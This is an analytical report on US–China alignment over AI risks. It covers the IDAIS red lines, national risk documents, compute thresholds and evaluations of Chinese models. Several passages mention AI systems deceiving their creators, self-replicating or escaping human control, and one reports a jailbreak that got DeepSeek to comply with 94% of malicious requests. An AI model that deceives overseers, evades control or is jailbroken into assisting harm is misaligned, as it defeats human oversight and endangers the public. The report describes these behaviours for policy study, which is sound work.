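In July 2025 the United States and China each had a nominee on the advisory panel, according to the UK government's list of members, *International AI Safety Report*. China's was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the American was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. In the edition of the report published seven months later, Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries with nominees, including China but not the United States.

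Bengio said the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond when a reporter asked about the decision. The government may have objected to the contents, but in January the United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, so the reason may have had little to do with AI.

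China's support is easy to overstate. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, and the panel provided only technical feedback. The UK government's list says that members will promote the findings in their own countries, but this duty falls on Yi Zeng and does not bind the Chinese ministries that regulate or fund AI. Beijing was at least comfortable enough with the report for the state-run China Daily to cover it at some length, including Bengio's remark that working with the contributors had left him hopeful.

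### Red lines from scientists

Scientists from the two countries have gone further in meetings that governments do not run. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings in the table, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports on the fifth.

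| Meeting | Main result |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | A call for global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | Proposals for enforcing the red lines |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | A statement on AI that acts against human intentions |
| London, April 2026 | A warning about AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse |

According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Yao signed the first three statements, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed those from Beijing and Venice. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises the Beijing red lines, which would prohibit AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The red lines also cover AI help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

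A red line is a kind of threshold, so these scientists had agreed on thresholds when their governments had not. But the lines are hard to apply. If a company's model writes most of the code for its successor and engineers approve each change after a quick look, the model is clearly helping to improve itself, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it is doing so "autonomously".

The Venice meeting considered how governments could enforce the red lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the participants included Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, both governance specialists. The participants proposed that developers demonstrate to their own national authorities that a system will not cross the lines. An international body would coordinate these authorities and could later set standards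 for checking that each country applied the rules. Countries might then refuse market access to those that did not comply. They also called for independent audits and research on verification, according to AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024).

Market access would give the United States and China little leverage over each other. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing could not threaten to shut them out, and Washington would struggle to keep out Chinese open-weight models. Futurism criticized the statement for a different reason, saying it had plenty on what governments should do but was vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. A government would need to know both to decide what to test for.

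The London statement was narrower. Its signatories warned that non-state actors with limited technical ability could acquire some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year.

IDAIS is one of several unofficial channels. In September 2026 Kimmel cited a count by Concordia AI of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. The count does not measure what those dialogues achieve. In a small poll by Kimmel, Track 2 and AI safety participants were more optimistic than former American officials about official progress on nearly every topic, and they considered the topics more urgent. This suggests a gap between the experts in these dialogues and the people who would have to negotiate. The former officials had seen many dialogues with China fail, while the other group may know more about the technology.

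Several of the same scientists, including Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Xue, have also tried to agree on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus* of 2025 drew on more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Researchers can endorse a list of open questions without agreeing on the answers, which probably makes such a list easier to write than a list of prohibitions.

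### The United Nations panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 people to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for terms ending in February 2029. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports two nominations each from the United States and China. Newpages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* identifies the Chinese members as Song Haitao, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes one of the Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, as an expert on AI for scientific discovery.

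The UN panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. China Daily (2026) described the report as a shared evidence base for member states. Its scope is broad, while Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier, partly to complement the panel's work.

The panel suits Beijing, which has long wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules on AI. Washington is warier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A scientific panel does not control AI, so a government could reject central control and still use the panel's findings. But the American members serve as independent experts and cannot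 speak for the administration. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats the Geneva meeting as one of several that summer at which the two countries moved further apart.

### Whether governments have used any of it

The clearest sign of expert influence is an essay from a Chinese think tank. On 13 May 2026, as Trump arrived in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) published an argument for coexistence with the United States. The essay cited the International AI Safety Report as evidence that general-purpose AI was advancing rapidly and that managing its risks had become a global problem, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. It also warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.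 CICIR's opinion matters because foreign analysts generally link it to the Ministry of State Security. But its essays are not government policy, and this one used the report to support a general point without adopting a threshold or test from it.

Chinese leaders have met the scientists. TMTPost reported that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, received Hinton and other conference guests on 24 July 2025. The next day Hinton and more than 20 other experts signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* recounts that the World AI Conference in the same city then released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals. Officials must have drafted the plan well before the statement was signed, so the statement cannot have inspired it. Ideas are more likely to reach the leadership through Chinese experts it already consults.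 Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference that AI able to improve itself could escape control.

On the American side, Bessent said in May 2026 that the coming talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Scientists at the London meeting had warned about much the same risk a month earlier. But Anthropic also released Mythos in April, and a Treasury official had put non-state actors on the agenda five days after the meeting ended. Alarm about Mythos could explain both the warning and the agenda.

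### Can the participants disagree?

A sceptical official could object that these texts record what a small circle already believed. If a third of AI scientists in each country think AI could escape human control, organisers who invite only from that third can produce a unanimous Chinese–American statement without changing anyone's mind. The International AI Safety Report and IDAIS also involve some of the same people. Bengio chairs the report and helped to found IDAIS, and the other three IDAIS founders and Hinton are among the report's senior advisers. Similar conclusions from the two projects should therefore not count as independent findings.

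The second part of the objection concerns experts' freedom to contradict their governments. Yi Zeng serves on China's national committee on AI governance and runs a Beijing institute for AI safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025). He would take a considerable risk by publicly contradicting his government. Warren, as a serving official, was hardly free to contradict hers, but an American professor who disagrees with Washington risks much less.

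The first part of the objection applies more to IDAIS than to the International AI Safety Report. The report's writers include Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and its senior advisers include his colleague Arvind Narayanan. Both are well-known critics of predictions that AI will soon escape control. Their involvement helps explain why the section on loss of control gives so much space to doubters.

Limits on what Chinese scientists can sign make their signatures more informative about Beijing. If they can sign only what the authorities tolerate, then the authorities tolerate a public warning about loss of control. This is useful but weak evidence, because the state gives up almost nothing by letting a professor sign a warning. The evidence would be stronger if prominent Chinese scientists called for a precaution that hurt Chinese companies, such as a limit on releasing open-weight models.

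Chinese experts do express reservations, most of which fit their government's interests. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessments that the United States defined alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models or scientific exchange. Her first point also applies to the International AI Safety Report, because few of its writers work in China.

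### How much the governments share

Bletchley passes the first test because both governments named misuse and loss of control as hazards. The International AI Safety Report has come closest to passing the second. Both governments had nominees on its panel in July 2025, but nominees could comment on a draft without their governments accepting its evidence. The United States then refused to back the 2026 edition, which weakened the case further. Yet three months later the US Treasury secretary wanted to negotiate over one of the dangers that edition describes, while China had backed it without committing itself to anything. Backing for a joint assessment is therefore a poor guide to whether a government believes the contents.

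Sharing evidence is also difficult in practice, because much of the report's evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from tests of closed American models, often by the companies that made them, and Chinese scientists cannot examine those models' weights. Soviet scientists in 1958 could at least analyse recordings of explosions themselves. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to decide together which capabilities to test and what evidence a developer should produce before release. They would also design independent checks that reveal neither model weights nor trade secrets. Such checks would need new technical methods, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both secure evaluation infrastructure and the assessment of loss-of-control risk.

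No government has adopted the scientists' red lines as a joint threshold, so the third test is not met. Bengio and colleagues suggest that this is partly a scientific problem. They write that it is still hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before compulsory precautions are justified. Even if governments chose a threshold, their experts might be unable to tell when a model had passed it, because several modest abilities could combine in ways nobody yet understands.

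The fourth test is not met either. At Bletchley the two governments promised to keep cooperating, but they did not say what either would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. The Venice statement describes such actions, from audits to exclusion from markets, but its signatories had no power to order them.

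## What official documents in each country list as AI risks

Each government also lists AI risks in documents for its own officials and companies. The two governments don't negotiate the wording of these documents, which include Chinese technical standards and a Californian law. The writers may still want to impress foreigners or please voters, but when the same hazard appears in both countries' documents, bargaining between the two governments can't be the explanation.

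### Forty-four documents side by side

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They include regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that laboratories release with new models. The study leaves out rules made below the national level. It also leaves out international declarations, because it focuses on what each country tells its domestic audience.

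Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and tagged 430 passages with the risk each described or the remedy it proposed, using categories adapted from AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI policy. Two of the researchers then separately graded how well the countries matched on each category. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that it overlapped with important differences, and "weak" that it mostly diverged.

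Agreement between the two countries was "strong" on only two risks, unreliable systems and too little information for users about the systems they use. It was "moderate" on five others, including poor cybersecurity and "dangerous capabilities" such as helping to make weapons, and "weak" on privacy. The two countries therefore agreed most on risks where they have little need to agree. For example, China benefits from reliable medical software whether or not American software is reliable.

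On remedies, they found strong overlap on using AI to improve safety and on consulting outside experts, and moderate overlap on testing, outside audits and registration. Overlap was "weak" on legal liability and on limiting inputs such as chips and data.

Documents from both countries mention chemical and biological weapons, but they lead to different tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank, initially put hazardous chemicals under "content security" in its tests, along with gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet.

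If a model gives a user a toxic gas recipe that is available in any public library, it fails the content test but adds little danger by the American standard. An American evaluator might be quite worried by a model that helps a user work out why a bacterial culture keeps dying, even though that model passes the content test because it never names a forbidden substance.

The comparison has weaknesses. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the 189 American ones. Another 161 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore mostly compared Chinese companies and regulators with an American administration that has since left office. They found some of the Chinese documents through a Concordia AI report on AI safety, which probably favoured texts that discuss safety.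 Their risk categories also omit military use and politically sensitive content, and they acknowledge that documents may not show how officials apply the rules.

### What the Chinese documents list

The main Chinese list comes from TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns of AI that copies itself, acquires resources and tries to "seize control from humans". That warning comes last among the ethical risks, after one about changes in traditional views on employment, fertility and education. Elsewhere, the framework lists export restrictions by "certain countries" as a risk to AI safety because they could cut off supplies of chips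 and software.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0, which TC260 released in September 2025. This version covers nearly thirty risks and adds a warning that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Human control now comes first in a list of principles, and the committee suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. For open-weight models, the committee proposes only to strengthen the assessment of security flaws, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. A stricter remedy would have hurt many Chinese developers.

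Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework are not binding. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules and keeps its influence by updating the framework annually. AI Safety in China reported on version 3.0 in September 2026, just before Xi's visit to Washington.

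The Chinese law in force deals mostly with content. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to sway opinion must register it with the Cyberspace Administration and submit a security assessment. The regulator had registered more than 700 generative models by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, sets more detailed requirements. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, the standard lists 31 categories of risk and specifies a filter of at least 10,000 keywords and a 5% limit on contaminated training data.

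Even this standard is officially only a recommendation, although China Briefing notes that regulators often use such standards to judge whether companies have obeyed binding laws. The rules have covered biological weapons less consistently than keywords. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TC260 mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

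In July 2026, TC260 published a draft standard that would grade AI applications from "low" to "extraordinarily major" by the likelihood and severity of harm. Both are parts of a threat model, so the draft brings the Chinese documents closer to a usable one. The draft applies to uses of AI, such as a diagnostic tool in a hospital, and standards of this type are usually recommendations.

### Washington and the states

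Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the government to test how useful frontier models are for cyberattacks and for making chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It says developers poorly understand how their models work, but treats this largely as an obstacle to using AI in defence. The plan also tells the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The American and Chinese lists of AI risks thus each include something the other government is accused of doing.

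The plan imposes no duties on developers. Trump's executive order of June 2026 formally imposes none either. Under the order, the government asks developers to let it test certain models before release. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion essay from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing.

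The binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers about 72 hours to report an incident.

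These laws cover the leading American laboratories, but they do not represent the position of the federal government, which negotiates with China. In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws that obstruct federal policy. If Bessent cited California's definition of loss of control to He Lifeng, he would be quoting the kind of law his own administration has tried to restrain.

| Hazard | Chinese wording | American wording | Duty in China | Duty in the United States |
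|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI makes attacks easier and could design cyber weapons | Federal: models useful for cyberattacks. California: attacks without meaningful human oversight | None specific to this hazard; TC260's advice does not bind | Federal: voluntary testing of models that meet a secret benchmark. California: binding above 10²⁶ operations |
| Biological weapons | Non-experts could design, make and use them | Federal: models useful for making weapons. California: expert-level help | Non-binding advice to keep sensitive data out of training | Federal: none on developers. California: binding above 10²⁶ operations |
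| Loss of control | AI could copy itself and seize control from humans | Federal: poorly understood models. California: a model that evades control | Non-binding advice to install circuit breakers | Federal: none. California: binding above 10²⁶ operations |
| Military use | "Cognitive warfare"; nothing on China's own forces | Federal: the armed forces should adopt AI faster | None in these texts | None in these texts; California exempts lawful federal activity |
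| Content and social stability | Threats to "ideological security" and social order | Federal: political bias in models | Binding registration and assessment of public services that can sway opinion | Federal: a condition of selling models to the government |

### The supposed line at 10²⁶

GCSP argues that countries are converging on a compute threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. It cites South Korea's AI law, China's TC260 framework and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress. If Washington and Beijing had independently chosen the same number, that would be a good start toward a shared threshold, the third of this report's tests.

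The claim about the United States is out of date at the federal level. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. Trump ended that requirement when he rescinded the order. His June 2026 order identifies models by what they can do in a cyber test, and the congressional bill is only a draft. State law still uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

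Version 1.0 of China's framework recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", but gives no number. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes five risk levels in the second version, based on a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer mentions a compute figure. The GCSP essay cannot have drawn on version 3.0, which came out later. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Chinese legal scholars have suggested registering models above a compute threshold, but only in proposals for a law that China has not passed. The claim that China has settled on a figure near 10²⁶ therefore has little basis.

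Even if both governments accepted the proposed range, it would not settle the matter, because a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations falls between its two ends.

The Chinese registration rules also apply to different models from the Californian law. They cover only services offered to the public. If a Hangzhou company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and let only its own engineers use it, the rules would not apply. The company would have to register a small news chatbot if it released one to the public, even if training it took a thousandth of the compute. In California, SB 53 would cover the large model even if the public never used it, but not the chatbot.

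The two countries are more alike in when they intervene. Compliance Week points out that both can now control the release of a model, China through the filing system it has run since 2023 and the United States through emergency measures. Their reasons for stopping a release would be very different.

### Similar words and similar beliefs

The resemblance between the two sets of documents could mean that Chinese and American officials fear the same things. It could also mean that one side copied the other's vocabulary or wanted to look responsible abroad, or that the terms only seem to match when the Chinese is translated into English.

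Sheehan and Singer give good evidence that TC260 wrote mainly for readers in China. The committee published version 2.0 of its framework at a Chinese cybersecurity event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later. The first version had already led to technical standards, and ten days after publishing the second, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework protects, among other things, humanity's long-term survival.

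But TC260 also issued both versions in English, and it described the first as a way to promote consensus among governments. A Chinese expert quoted in China Daily praised the second for aligning further with international norms. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, discusses American model tests in a white paper. Chinese drafters clearly knew what foreign lists contained and may have included some hazards because people expect a modern framework to have them. Drafters can still come to believe in a hazard they borrowed from a foreign list, since engineers who have to write a standard for circuit breakers must consider what would make them use one.

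Translation adds to the difficulty. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so a regulator who promises AI *anquan* may mean preventing accidents, hacking or subversive content. "Loss of control" is also ambiguous. In the English text of version 1.0, the phrase refers to ordinary systems, such as self-driving cars, failing because of misuse or an attack. Version 2.0 applies it to the spread of knowledge about weapons. Both documents also discuss AI escaping human control, which is what Americans usually mean by the phrase. Negotiators could agree to discuss "loss of control" but have different subjects in mind. Xiao has proposed talks on terminology and risk frameworks, according to AI Safety in China, and these would help prevent such misunderstandings.

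The priorities in official documents probably reveal more than the lists of risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A think tank that only wanted to please foreign safety researchers would be unlikely to publish that ranking. The newsletter also notes that China's arms control white paper warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but omitted cyber misuse and AI's other weapons risks.

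American wording deserves the same suspicion. Siddiqui and colleagues observe that the second Trump administration avoids the term "safety", which Biden's order uses throughout. The technology had not become safer when the administration changed. Federal documents reflect what each administration wants to emphasise, and a Chinese analyst could reasonably doubt that the current wording will outlast this administration.

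Spending and enforcement would be better evidence. For example, the Cyberspace Administration could refuse to register a Chinese model that avoids every forbidden political topic because it gives testers useful help with a pathogen. It would then be hard to argue that the regulator was only borrowing language. An order to keep a powerful model's weights private would be even more convincing, because a Chinese company would lose users abroad. The number of biologists and the amount of computing power that regulators assign to testing could also show their priorities. In the United States, the equivalents would be a properly funded federal testing centre and a fine under SB 53, though California caps its fines at $1 million per violation. In China, a company that mishandles personal data can be fined 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its annual turnover, according to China Briefing.

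Chinese companies' record so far is mixed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. The Georgetown translators of the generative AI standard doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter measures against companies competing so fiercely. But AI Safety in China reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot AI had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Those steps may reflect real concern about cyberattacks, but the companies also had American sanctions to worry about.

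Both governments probably believe that AI could help third parties carry out cyberattacks and make weapons. Chinese experts seem to accept loss of control as a real but distant problem. China's binding rules leave little doubt that Beijing's most firmly established concern is what AI systems tell the Chinese public.

### Where the lists fall on the four levels

Cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons pass the first test because both national governments list them as risks without needing to please each other. Loss of control is a weaker pass because the clearest American wording comes from California, not the federal government. Military use fails because neither country lists its own armed forces as a source of danger. The two governments also have different concerns about content, with Beijing worried about threats to social order and Washington about political bias.

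The documents fail the second test because the two countries' evaluations of chemical knowledge measure different things. The governments also have no common threshold. The American cyber benchmark is secret, the Chinese draft standard grades applications, and the one precise definition of a catastrophe comes from California rather than either national government. Either government may stop a dangerous model at home, but these documents do not require it to tell the other.

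## Disputes over what the other side's models can do

Chinese and American documents name many of the same hazards, but the two sides agree much less about what a particular model can do, what it cost, or where its abilities came from. The best-known dispute is over the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later.

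### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company stated that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the cost of training R1.

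An outsider can check whether such a run was possible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and read 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip would have had to sustain about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An H800 can do that, so the number is plausible for what it covers.

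Many commentators compared DeepSeek's reported cost for one training run with the billions that American companies were spending in total. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a closer comparison in January 2025, writing that one of his company's mid-sized models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that measure, DeepSeek had saved a good deal of money, but far less than 99%. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. That estimate and DeepSeek's reported cost can both be right, because a company needs far more chips for all its research than for one training run.

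NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes the more serious charge that the $5.6 million figure is misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models. The advisory lists twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train "R1 and V3". One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after both Chinese models came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. But then much of the list would be irrelevant to the cost DeepSeek published in December 2024, because only the older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have supplied data for that training run.

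### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. Four American models beat three DeepSeek models on nearly all of the 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI's parent institute, NIST (2025), reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it weaker than older American models at cyber and software work.

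By spring 2026 the centre was expressing its results as a lag in months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five fields and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from all the results, giving each field equal weight. It then converts ability to a scale on which a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

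In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) added a model from another Chinese developer. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | Not tested | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
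| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones in mathematics and science but fall far behind on security puzzles and PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so no developer could have trained on its questions.

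Later in July CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench. K3 did not gain full control of a target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 of them on average. The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it six and seven times. Real networks would be harder to attack, since this one had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

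### Objections to the tests

DeepSeek's own estimate of how far V4 trailed the frontier was closer to CAISI's than CAISI's report suggests. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months and wrote that DeepSeek's data put V4 about level with models that were two months old. But DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper that V4 was roughly three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

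The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. A political motive is possible, but the two charts also draw on different tasks, which could explain the difference.

CAISI's test design counts against the idea that it set out to embarrass Chinese developers. It chose its tests for V4 before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check it was running the model properly. It gave GLM-5.2 the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also reported that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

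The comparisons of safeguards are more open to criticism. CAISI tested American models with the extra filters their companies add for the public, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai might use on its own service. Criminals can also run the downloaded weights without those filters, so the results are useful to defenders, but they are a poor measure of how careful Z.ai is with its own customers.

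CAISI's choice of what to test also gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss its work. The 2025 evaluation counted how often models repeated misleading "Chinese Communist Party narratives" and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. An American company might well want to know that before using a model. But a Chinese official who reads it next to the cyber results will probably conclude that the tests are part of a political campaign, and may then ignore the cyber results too.

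### Why the lag has so many values

Other organisations have made their own estimates. UK AISI measured the gap in cyber skills between open-weight models and the most capable closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports figures from Mozilla and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Heffernan's market commentary *United States vs China* (2026) cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

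| Estimate by | Model | Abilities compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, according to CFR | DeepSeek V4 | Reasoning and work as an agent | 3–6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | About 7 |
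| Mozilla, according to Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models | Overall | 3–6 |
| Epoch AI, according to Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 | Overall | 6–7 |
| Institute for Progress, according to Heffernan | Chinese models | Overall | About 6.5 |

GLM-5.2 has lags of four, six and seven months, depending on the task testers gave it. It is better at finding a flaw in a piece of code than at keeping a long attack going. The choice of task matters just as much in comparisons between American models, where national bias can't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 beats Mythos Preview at security puzzles but loses to it at building attacks.

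The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the best American model scored 100 in November, its successor scored 110 in February, and a Chinese model scored 107 in June. Matching the Chinese model with the nearest weaker American model gives a lag of seven months, while matching it with the nearest stronger one gives four. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 107 in early January, which gives a lag of about five months.

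Estimates of the American lead also depend on which models are counted. Counting only public releases leaves out Mythos Preview and gives a smaller lead. Companies also have unreleased models that no outside ranking covers.

Chinese state media prefer to express the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such a percentage can mean little, as a similar figure in Stanford University's AI Index, cited by Heffernan, shows. It is based on Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese score. The zero on that scale is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing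 anything about the models. A 39-point gap means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

The sharpest American claim concerns cyber skills. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, rejects the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind." It cites an American developer that found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. The report dates this finding to September, five months after Anthropic had decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. The committees' own evidence therefore implies a lag of about five months, which is barely less than six and within the range that UK AISI had already published. The change was that anyone could now download a model with this ability.

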